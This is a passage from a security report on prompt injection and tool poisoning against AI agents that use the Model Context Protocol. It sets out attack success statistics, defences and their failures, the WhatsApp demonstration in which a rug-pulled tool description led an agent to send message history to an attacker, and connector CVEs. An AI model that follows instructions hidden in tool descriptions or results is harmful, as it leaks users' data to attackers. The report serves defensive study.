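Real attempts are not independent, partly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 10% chance of success in one scenario in ten and no chance in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but repeated attempts can never succeed in more than one scenario in ten.

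| Attempts | Every scenario equally weak | One scenario in ten weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |

In the second case, an attacker who keeps trying almost always succeeds in the weak scenarios and never succeeds elsewhere. Opus 5's computer-use results have this pattern. Shade succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts, and every success was in the same scenario. Its success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero across the 2,600 attempts in the other thirteen. A company would want to know whether its own use of the assistant resembles the weak scenario, which it can't learn from the 0.54% average.

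The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 also rose more slowly than it would if attempts were independent. At 4.7% per attempt, independent attempts would succeed at least once 38% of the time after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

An attacker who finds out why one attempt failed can make the next one better. Anthropic considers its adaptive tests harsher than real conditions, because a real attacker doesn't know exactly how the target has set up its assistant and risks detection with every try. This is reasonable for an assistant that a company built for itself, but less so for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it in private. ReLeak used AI agents to refine its attacks on Copilot, and a criminal who did the same would need to send the victim only the version that worked.

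An attacker can also try many targets instead of repeatedly trying one. If an email has a 0.2% chance of working on any one assistant and reaches 10,000 of them, it will succeed against 20 on average. That average holds even if the attempts are not independent, though the actual number may then vary widely.

### Training, marking and classifiers

Developers have three main ways to make a model less likely to follow injected instructions. One is to train it to rank sources of instruction. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then text from tools. They generated training examples in which an instruction from a lower-ranking source conflicted with one from a higher-ranking source, and rewarded the model for behaving as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They also included examples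 in which the lower-ranking instruction fitted the user's purpose, so that the model would not learn to ignore all lower-ranking instructions.

Ranking works only if the model can tell where text came from. An email the assistant retrieves arrives as a tool result, but the same email pasted into the chat arrives as part of the user's message. This may be why Opus 5.5 improved on web pages and tools but got worse on pasted text, although the pattern alone doesn't prove it.

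Another approach marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested several kinds of marking in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The simplest puts markers before and after the text. A stronger version inserts a special character between all the words. The strongest encodes the text so that it looks nothing like ordinary language, but only capable models can read the result reliably. In tests with fixed attacks, marking cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%, with little loss in performance on ordinary tasks.

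Classifiers are separate programs, often small AI models, that screen text before the main model acts on it. Anthropic's probes screen tool results in this way. A classifier can catch an injection that the main model would have followed, but it can also block harmless messages. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can block many more legitimate messages than attacks. If one email in 10,000 carries an attack and a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block about a hundred legitimate emails for every attack that arrives.

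An attacker has to get past all three methods when they are used together. But multiplying their failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if they fail independently, and a disguised instruction might deceive both the classifier and the model. Anthropic designed auto mode with this in mind. Its probes inspect incoming content, and its other classifier judges the action the model is about to take, so the same disguise is less likely to defeat both.

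### Published defences against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. The defences included marking, special training and classifiers. Previously reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them.

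The researchers attacked each defence with methods that adapted to it. An automated attacker had many attempts and used the result of each to choose its next text. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the twelve defences. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against spotlighting on AgentDojo's tasks.

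The original developers' figures were accurate for the attacks they used, but they wrongly treated good results against known attacks as evidence about attackers who would study the defence. The study's title refers to the advantage these attackers gain by going last. The study is weaker evidence about any particular attack on a company, because its attackers had more time, feedback and expertise than most criminals will bring to a single target. But criminals can copy a successful method once it is published.

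Some model-level defences may hold. When Shade trained directly on the computer-use test cases, it broke one of 14 scenarios against Opus 5, compared with seven against Opus 4.8. That is much better evidence than a low score on a fixed list of attacks. The coding figures deserve less confidence because Shade had trained against older models, and an attacker who trained on Opus 5 itself might do better.

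### An audit of a filter for MCP

A defence can also look better or worse depending on how its developers count its decisions. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own filter, CASCADE. It checks text against a list of suspicious patterns, then measures how closely the text resembles known attacks and known harmless messages. It can allow the text, block it or refer it to a person. In one version, a small language model reviews some of the unclear cases.

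The filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags. Without the language model, this rate was 11.70% if referring a text to a person counted as flagging it, and 1.51% if only blocking it did. Both figures describe the same decisions on the same 5,000 samples, so a developer could truthfully publish either. The filter referred 68.5% of all the samples to a person. An office could not work with that many referrals, but the figure would probably be lower in real use because most office email is harmless. Only about 1,500 of the 5,000 samples were harmless, an estimate based on the 23 harmless samples the filter blocked and the 1.51% rate.

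The test data also distorted the results. To enlarge the collection, the researchers had inserted existing texts into one of five standard passages, producing 65.6% of the samples this way. The standard passage alone was enough to identify whether a sample was an attack. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared the same texts with and without the passage, adding it raised the detection rate from 86.0% to 98.0% and cut the false-positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2%. A filter that performed well on these samples might therefore do much worse on real messages.

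The audit found that the software had not worked as its developers described. One component was supposed to check the AI application's replies, but the collection contained none, so the software ran it on a copy of the incoming text. All 23 cases in which the software blocked a harmless sample came from this component. The language model handled about a third of the requests and took 2.5 seconds for each. It turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, which would have saved a person a great deal of checking but did not change the overall score when referrals already counted as flags.

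Few developers examine their own results this closely, and other MCP defences may have similar problems. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed six and found that no two published figures were comparable. Only three had a usable false-positive rate. One of those, MCPShield, wrongly refused between 2.35% and 29.41% of harmless servers, depending on the language model it used. Another combined several protections and cut the share of tasks that agents completed from 93.5% to 78.4%. A company that looked only at how many attacks these systems stopped would miss these drawbacks.

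### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Some developers think prompt injection is becoming a manageable risk because attacks succeed less often. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in July by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and found this more exciting than its scores on other tests. In their view, injection is becoming more like email fraud, which companies never eliminate but keep at a tolerable level through several imperfect protections. The figures support this view. Attackers need more attempts than before, each attempt risks discovery, and safeguards stop many attacks that the model alone would not.

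Security researchers often use a different standard and count a protection that only usually works as a failure. Willison (2025) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". That was before the gains of 2026, but the argument doesn't depend on a particular success rate, because attackers look for the 0.2% of cases in which a model fails, and failed emails cost them almost nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several universities, argues that making models more robust is useful but insufficient, and that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the surrounding system.

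AI labs do not promise to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, The Decoder reported. Google DeepMind, describing its work on Gemini in May 2025, said that no model is completely immune and that it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. In November 2025, after reducing the success rate of attacks on its browsing agent to about 1%, Anthropic said that this rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

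Much of the disagreement is about what a successful attack could do. A 0.2% chance that a malicious email succeeds may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a wrongly moved meeting, which an employee can notice and correct, but it is hard to accept if one email could expose every customer record, particularly when the sender can try again the next day.

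## Tool descriptions that mislead the model

Tool descriptions are also outside text, and whoever controls a server can write instructions into them. Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata, such as the names of the values the tool accepts. The term comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer published in April 2025. Invariant Labs develops security software for AI agents.

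An injected email works only if the assistant retrieves it, but tool descriptions are in the context before the model calls any tool. In the office example, the database server's descriptions could include an instruction about outgoing mail that leads the model to send the supplier's message to the wrong address, even though moving a meeting does not involve the database. The conversation record would then show a call to the company's usual mail server and none to the database.

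Users seldom see tool descriptions, because many applications show only a tool's name or a short summary. Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, using a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read files of login credentials and pass their contents to the tool in an extra field. Cursor asked the user to approve the addition, but its dialog did not show everything in that field. A malicious description can also take effect later. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes an attack in which the model sends the attacker the conversation so far once the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you".

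Tool poisoning is harder to start than an email attack, because somebody has to connect the attacker's server. But many people connect servers with little checking. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% told readers to run a server straight from an online code repository without verifying its integrity. A malicious server on the user's computer may not need to mislead the model, since its code can do damage directly. Poisoned descriptions matter most when the server has little access of its own, because they can lead the assistant to use its other connections for the attacker.

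### Four forms

The simplest kind of misleading description contains a hidden instruction, as in the tool for adding numbers, but the wording can be much milder than an order. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather tool whose description includes a request for relevant information about the user to improve accuracy. An attacker could write that request, but so could an ordinary developer who wants more data than the tool needs.

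In a rug pull, a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. This is possible because servers are free to update their tool lists. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has let applications store a server's list for a period that the server suggests. Storing the list can delay a harmful change, but when the period ends, the application fetches whatever list the server then offers.

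In shadowing, one server's tool description changes how the model uses another server's tool. This works because the model reads all the descriptions together before it chooses a tool and fills in the values. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports tests in which a malicious description could change the recipient of an email even though the model never called the malicious tool.

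The remaining form relies on two tools with identical or confusingly similar names. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a hypothetical fake document scanner that copies the name, description and claimed publisher of a real one. An application might list both, or treat them as duplicates and keep the fake because it found that one first. Every document the user scans with the fake goes to the attacker. The paper calls this impersonation "tool poisoning", which can confuse readers of the literature. The attack need not involve prompt injection, since a false identity is enough to mislead both the model and the user.

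### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a rug pull with shadowing. The researchers connected an agent to a legitimate server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to their own server, which offered a random fact of the day. The user saw a harmless description and approved the tool. The second time the fact server started, it supplied a different description, and the application did not notify the user.

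The new description contained instructions about the WhatsApp tool. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent replaced the recipient's number with the attacker's and added the message history it had retrieved earlier. The agent sent the data through WhatsApp and never called the fact tool. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, because the server only had to supply text.

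The application asked the user to approve the outgoing message. But the dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong, and the user had to scroll sideways to see the stolen history. Requiring human approval offers little protection if the person can't easily see what the agent is about to do.

Invariant Labs then tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. The agent leaked the user's contacts, but the researchers had to adapt the text and found this version slightly harder to carry out. They suggested that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, perhaps because developers have trained them to rank sources of instruction.

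### Success rates in tests

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned tool. They gave the model the request, the poisoned tool and one server's genuine tools, then recorded which tools it tried to call. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted.

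Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks that changed a value in a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that added an unrelated action to the user's task succeeded less often, at 26.7%, possibly because the extra call was easier to recognise as wrong.

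Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they are better at following instructions. Their evidence is strong for reasoning, which raised the attack success rate against all four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 14.0% to 41.8% for the smallest. Their evidence on size is weaker, because with reasoning on, attacks succeeded less often against the second-smallest version than against the smallest.

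The researchers also put attack texts from InjecAgent, an older test of injection through tool results, into tool descriptions. These attacks succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. The texts contained an order but no condition for carrying it out, so models that read them before receiving a task mostly ignored them. A model's resistance to instructions hidden in emails is therefore poor evidence of its resistance to poisoned descriptions, and developers need to test the two separately.

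MCPTox tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and its attacks did not adapt to the model, so its rates are a poor guide to newer models or adaptive attackers. Jamshidi and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-5.3, along with DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5, on tools they built. In the worst configuration without added defences, poisoned descriptions led to unsafe calls in 36% of trials. Because this figure is a maximum, it can't be compared with the MCPTox average.

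### Differences between applications

MCPTox tested models without the applications around them. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tried four poisoned tools on seven AI applications (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026). They call the applications clients, although MCP's term is hosts. A "partial" result means that the attack worked to some extent or that the user had a chance to notice it.

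| Application | Reading private files | Logging the user's activity | Creating a deceptive link | Running a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
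| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |

The applications blocked 16 of the 28 attacks, and five succeeded fully. Two of those five are weaker evidence because Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when explicitly instructed to, so the description alone might not have been enough.

Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their test can't separate the effects of the two. Cursor ran with its default selection of models, Gemini CLI used a Google model, and Langflow used an older version of Claude, so Cursor's poor results could be partly due to its models. The application does make some difference, since Claude Desktop and Claude Code both ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only Claude Desktop fully blocked the attempt to read private files.

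Many of the blocked attacks failed because the model refused. Five of the seven applications did not check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partially. A company that switches to a cheaper model inside the same application might therefore lose much of its protection without warning. Gemini CLI and Claude Code blocked the deceptive link only because they run in a text terminal, where the attack could not produce a clickable link.

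### Weaknesses in the protocol

Maloyan and Namiot attribute part of the risk to MCP itself, and identify three weaknesses in its specification:

- A server declares its own capabilities, and the client has no way to verify them.
- Through a feature called sampling, a server can ask the host's model to generate text. The host may pass on the server's prompt as if the user had written it.
- Text from all connected servers enters one context without a record of where it came from, so a hostile server can influence calls to the others.

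Researchers ran 847 attack scenarios on three models from 2024, using five MCP servers. For comparison, they connected the same tools through direct function calls. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% without it. The gap was widest for attacks that spread from one server to another, at 61.3% against 19.7%. Sampling attacks, which have no equivalent outside MCP, succeeded 67.2% of the time. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers' test application assembled the context, which MCP does not specify.

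Maloyan and Namiot also designed an extension called AttestMCP. An authority run by a platform company such as Anthropic issues each server a signed certificate listing its capabilities. The server authenticates every message, and sampling requests carry a label showing which server sent them. By default, the user must approve any transfer of data between servers. AttestMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%.

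The approval rule may account for much of this fall, since a signature does not change the text that the model reads. Maloyan and Namiot measured the effect of separating servers on both attacks and ordinary work:

| Rule for data passing between servers | Cross-server attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
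| No transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The researchers report a cross-server rate of 8.7% for AttestMCP, the same as for a complete ban, although the extension is supposed to ask the user. If they used a ban in that test, it also prevented the agents from completing about a third of the tasks they could otherwise complete.

The attacks were in retrieved files, tool results and sampling requests, not tool descriptions, so the 12.4% is not a success rate for tool poisoning. The researchers did not try to bypass AttestMCP, and they assumed that users would examine each approval request carefully. They acknowledge that the extension can't stop a server with valid credentials from supplying harmful content. It also can't help someone who installs a malicious server that never offered a certificate.

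The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecates sampling, which reduces the weakness without removing it. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months, but developers should not add it to new software. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* gives complexity and low adoption as the main reasons, and acknowledges that sampling lets attackers attempt prompt injection and data theft. Because few applications support sampling, the 67.2% success rate was never relevant to most users.

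Under the new version, a server can send a sampling request only in its reply to a message from the client, rather than at any time, so a hostile server must wait until the client contacts it. The server can still choose the prompt, and the Model Context Protocol changelog lists no rule requiring applications to label such prompts as the server's. Removing sampling would stop servers from sending prompts this way but would not fix the other two weaknesses.

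### Remedies, and a description that passes most of them

Developers and researchers have proposed four main remedies: showing users the full description, pinning an approved version, signing the description, and having a registry review it. Each can stop some attacks, but a description can be harmful without a false identity or a later change. Suppose a real company offers the wholesaler a scheduling tool under its own name. In the description, the company instructs the assistant to include the user's recent emails with each request, so that the tool can suggest better times. The company signs the description and never alters it, but sells what it learns from the emails, including the wholesaler's prices.

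Invariant Labs recommends showing users the full description and marking which parts only the model would normally see. This would expose a crude hidden instruction, such as the one in the tool for adding numbers. In the scheduling case, a careful reader could see the request for emails and refuse it. But a busy employee might accept the stated reason, especially after approving many similar tools. Readers also can't tell from the description what the company does with the emails afterwards.

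Pinning ties the user's approval to one version of a tool's description. Before using the tool, the application computes a hash of the description, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text, and compares it with the hash of the approved version. If the two differ, the application can block the tool until somebody approves the new version. This would have stopped the WhatsApp attack when the description changed. It would not have stopped the scheduling tool, whose description was harmful from the start. Pinning also doesn't prevent changes in the server's behaviour, so a remote tool can begin storing emails it previously discarded while its description stays the same.

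Signing establishes who published a description. In the scheme Bhatt and colleagues propose, the publisher signs each version with a private key, and the application checks the signature with the matching public key. Each new version requires fresh approval, and the signed text lists the permissions the tool needs. An impostor who copies the document scanner's name and description can't produce the real publisher's signature. But the scheduling company can sign its own description, and the check will succeed. The signature would help the wholesaler prove who made the request and let other customers block that publisher, but only after somebody discovered the harm.

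A registry is a catalogue of servers, and its operators can examine a server before listing it. Of the four remedies, this is the only one in which an independent expert might judge whether the request for emails is reasonable. A registry that looks only for hidden instructions would probably accept the scheduling tool, while one that requires each tool to collect no more data than it needs could reject it. Reviewers would still have to rely on the company's account of how it uses the data, unless they could inspect its systems.

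Manual review is also expensive, and automated review misses attacks. Jamshidi and colleagues combined signature checks, a second model that vetted descriptions, and limits on tool calls, but unsafe calls still occurred in 15% of trials. Shadowing is also hard for a registry to catch, because it usually examines servers one at a time and can't know which others a user will connect. A remote server could also send reviewers a harmless description and customers a different one. Pinning can prevent that switch if the registry publishes the hash of the version it reviewed and applications refuse any other version.

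## Software flaws and compromised packages in connectors

A connector is also ordinary software, and an attacker can break into it without misleading any model. In the office example, the database server runs under an employee's account and can usually read the same files as any other program the employee starts. An attacker who controls the server can copy the customer records directly, however well the model resists prompt injection.

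A break-in through a connector can start with a bug in legitimate code, a package written to do harm, or a legitimate package that changes hands or loses its maintainer. Updates fix bugs, but they can also deliver malicious code.

### Mistakes in honest code

The CVE catalogue of publicly known software flaws lists CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that lets AI applications built for local servers connect to remote ones. When a remote server requires a sign-in, it sends mcp-remote the web address of a login page, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains that a malicious server could send a specially written address instead. On Windows, mcp-remote passed this address to a program that runs commands, and that program executed part of the address as a command. The attacker could then do anything on the computer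 that the user could. On macOS and Linux, JFrog showed only that an attacker could start programs, with limited control over them.

The flaw affected anyone who used versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 to connect to a malicious or hijacked server. It also affected people who connected to a legitimate server without encryption, because an attacker on the same local network could replace the server's reply. The attack took place during sign-in, before the model had called any of the server's tools. JFrog rated the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10, and version 0.1.16 fixed it.

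CVE-2025-49596 was a flaw in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for developers to test MCP servers, which had over 38,000 downloads a week according to the security company Tenable. Part of the Inspector runs in the background and starts whatever program its web interface requests. Before version 0.14.1, it did not check who was making the request. If a developer visited a malicious website while the Inspector was running, the site could send a request through the developer's browser and take control of the computer. Attackers on the same network could send a request directly.

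Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, reports that the flaw has a severity score of 9.4 and that some Inspectors were reachable from the open internet. Anthropic fixed the flaw by requiring a secret token with each request, refusing requests from unknown websites, and accepting connections only from the same computer.

Server-side request forgery is a flaw that lets an attacker choose which addresses a server contacts. The server may be able to reach internal systems that the attacker can't, including the service that gives cloud computers their credentials. In MCP, the model often supplies the address in a tool call, so an attacker could exploit the flaw through an injected instruction.

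Independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found the same flaw in servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five had fixed it by October 2026, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google's flaw, CVE-2026-14540, affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its MCP Toolbox for Databases and had a severity score of 8.0. The toolbox did not check whether a request would reach an internal address. One of the two document-fetching tools in JPMorgan's server accepted only approved sites, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

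Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would make the same mistake. The five cases support this, since the organisations that made it included some with large security teams. The cases don't show how common the flaw is, because that also depends on how many servers Mohiuddin examined. Mohiuddin told Stanciuc about unresolved findings in five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims.

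### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let AI agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Its developer published it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 contained one extra line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

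The model could not detect that the server was adding an extra recipient. It called the tool with the right recipient and text, and the server sent the email and reported success. An employee who carefully checked each message before approving it would also have missed the extra recipient, because the server added it after approval. Checking the tool's description for changes would not have helped, since the theft required changing only the code.

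Postmark described the package as an impersonation and said it had not published its own server on npm before the incident. Koi reported that the developer had copied code from Postmark's official repository, but also used a real name and had a record of legitimate projects. It is unclear whether the developer planned the theft from the start. Either way, 15 working versions had given users reason to trust the package.

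The scale of the theft is also uncertain. Koi estimated that the package stole 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and assumed that each of the resulting 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* put total downloads at just over 1,643, so the weekly figure can't have held for much more than a week. Some of those downloads may also have been harmless versions. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but installed copies kept sending emails to the developer's address.

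### Packages that change hands or lose their maintainer

Attackers have taken over maintainers' accounts in older package registries and released malicious updates. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, looked for signs of similar changes in the public MCP registry. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different internet host while keeping their registered name. MCP does not alert existing users to such a move.

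A new host could mean that an attacker has taken over the server or that the owner changed hosting companies. Kraishan did not contact the servers, so the 4.2% shows only how often a takeover could have gone unnoticed. Servers that had changed without an obvious sign, such as a new package name, had about three times the odds of a serious scanner finding. This doesn't establish that the changes were suspicious, because large, active projects may change more often and also contain more code for a scanner to flag.

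Abandoned packages become riskier over time, because nobody fixes flaws that researchers find later. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned. Padilla, in *Exposed by Design* (2026), tried to report flaws to the developers of public servers and found that some had abandoned the code while the server was still online. Popularity is a weak guide to safety. In Kraishan's data, servers with more stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to show approval, were only slightly less likely to have a serious finding.

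### The dispute over how applications start local servers

To start a local MCP server, an AI application runs a command stored in its settings, usually the name of a program and the file it should open. MCP's software development kits execute this command without checking that it starts an MCP server. If it does something else, the application receives an error, but only after the command has run. This causes no trouble when the application's developer writes the command, but an outsider who can supply it can run anything on the machine.

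In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical design flaw in MCP itself. The company's researchers had run commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 reports to developers. In a technical account, OX Security described several of the cases:

- Letta, a platform for building agents, offered users only remote servers in its interface. Its systems also accepted settings for local ones, so the researchers altered a request and ran commands on Letta's own machines.
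- Flowise, another agent-building tool, allowed only certain programs. The researchers used one of the permitted programs to start a different one.
- In the code editor Windsurf, injected text led the AI agent to add a malicious server to its own settings, and the editor started it. OX called this a zero-click attack, although the user first had to visit a website and copy a prompt.

OX Security's headline figures were 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and an upper estimate of 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures are much weaker evidence than the six platforms. Downloading a development kit creates a risk only if the resulting application lets outsiders influence the command, and many applications don't. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* describes 7,374 servers as confirmed vulnerable, but OX Security's own summary describes its 7,000-plus servers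 only as accessible or exposed.

OX Security contacted Anthropic in January 2026. In a reply quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic called the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and a "secure default". Stdio is the channel between an application and a local server. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic issued no public statement, so its position is known mostly through OX. Google described the behaviour in its command-line agent as a known issue with no fix planned soon. LangChain, which makes a popular library for building agents, said that application developers were responsible for checking input from untrusted sources.

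The Model Context Protocol maintainers write in their *Security Policy* that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the stdio channel is not a sandbox. This is a good answer for someone who chooses to install a server, since any installed program can do harm, but it does not settle cases such as Letta's, in which an outsider supplied a command to a company's machine.

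OX Security proposed limiting applications to a fixed list of commands, or requiring developers to set an option marked as unsafe before running any others. VentureBeat gives the strongest technical objection, that filtering commands would either break local servers or move the attack elsewhere. The Flowise case supports this objection, because a permitted program was enough to get around the filter. The unsafe option would avoid the problem because it filters nothing and only requires developers to opt in explicitly, but it would not protect an application whose developer turned it on carelessly.

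The developers who let outsiders supply commands made the immediate error in these cases. But SecurityWeek quotes OX's complaint that MCP places "the entire burden of security on the downstream developer", and the complaint has some merit. Even Anthropic, which designed the protocol, made the same mistake in its own tool, MCP Inspector, which accepted commands from strangers in 2025. A clearer default in MCP's development kits could make the error easier to avoid, as parameterised queries did for SQL injection, though developers still write code that is vulnerable to SQL injection.

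### Surveys of public servers

Researchers can't tell from individual cases how common flaws are, so several have examined large numbers of servers, either by searching their code or by testing them while they run. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of open-source servers by Hasan and colleagues.

| Survey | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Automated analysis of code | 7.2% had general security flaws; 5.5% had signs of tool poisoning |
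| Kraishan | 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry | Search for suspicious patterns in code | 11.1% had a high-severity finding, or about 7.6% after correction for false alarms |
| Padilla | 414 servers on the open internet | Tests on running servers | 68 flaws confirmed by hand |

The 7.2% and 7.6% figures measure different things, although they look consistent. Most of Kraishan's serious findings were servers that accept network connections without checking who is connecting. The scanner flagged this problem in 9.57% of the sample.

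A scanner's finding doesn't prove that the code can be exploited. A scanner can detect code that passes text to a command, but it often can't determine whether an outsider controls the text or whether another part of the program checks it first. Kraishan read 42 flagged examples in each of seven categories and found that 56% overall were real. For command injection, in which outside text becomes part of a command, only 7 of the 42 were real.

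Kraishan corrected the figure for each category by multiplying the share of servers flagged by the share of checked examples that were real problems. For unchecked network access, 30 of the 42 examples were real, so the figure fell from 9.57% to about 6.8%. The corrected figures may be slightly low because they leave out flaws the scanner missed. Kraishan found two real problems in 120 files the scanner had not flagged. Kraishan judged which problems were real only by reading the code, without running the servers or trying to attack them.

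Padilla tested running servers in July 2026, which gives stronger evidence about each flaw. One search tool returned far more than usual when Padilla sent it a standard test for SQL injection, and the maintainer released a fix. The evidence was less conclusive for another server, which took 11.9 seconds to respond when told to fetch the internal address that supplies cloud credentials, but 0.3 seconds for a comparison request. Padilla took this as confirmation that the server could reach the address. A long delay can also mean that a request went unanswered until it timed out, and Padilla deliberately did not retrieve any credentials to find out.

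Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, the standard way to sign in and grant limited access to an account. Excluding servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error probably raised that share. Some servers without OAuth used other credentials, such as fixed keys, so not all of them were open to anyone. In the one scan that counted servers whose tools anyone could call, 106 of 464 (about 23%) were open in this way.

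The surveys also cover different populations. Padilla could not test local servers, which may be the majority. Public servers include many short-lived experiments, and 193 of the 464 servers in that scan were unreachable three days later. A company that uses a few connectors from established suppliers can't treat any of these rates as an estimate of its own risk.

### New weaknesses in the July 2026 revision

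The July 2026 revision of MCP removed some targets for attack, including session identifiers that an attacker could steal to impersonate a user. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri write in *The New MCP Specification* that it also created new ones. They work for Akamai, which sells protection for web services. They analyzed the specification before its release, so they were predicting mistakes that developers might make, not reporting flaws in working servers.

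One prediction concerns the identifiers that servers now use to keep track of unfinished work. Suppose the wholesale company runs an ordering server that gives a customer the identifier 1041. That customer could try 1042 and, if the server did not check who owned it, see or change a stranger's order. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of an identifier as proof of identity, and advises them to use random identifiers and store each one with the user it belongs to. If a server skips the ownership check, then, its implementer has made a mistake. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that an identifier with unlimited power would only have "moved the risk from one layer to another".

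Clients can also attach extra information to each message, but the protocol does not verify it. A server would make a similar error if it gave someone administrator powers because this information listed them as an administrator.

Another risk is that a web request's headers may not match its body. The body contains the full message, and the headers are short labels that other systems can read quickly. The revision repeats the type of request and the tool's name in the headers, which helps a gateway, a program between the AI application and its connectors that checks, limits and records calls. An attacker could describe a harmless request in the headers and put a harmful one in the body, hoping that the gateway would approve the first and the server would carry out the second.

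Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* explains that servers must reject requests whose headers and body disagree, so an attack that relies on a mismatch works only if an implementer has broken this rule. Tigera, a network security company, still recommends that gateways read the body before allowing a sensitive call, because the header may correctly name the tool for sending email, but a gateway may also need to know the recipient. Developers can also choose to copy other values from a tool call into headers, but copying a password or a customer's details is a mistake because every system that logs the headers may store them.

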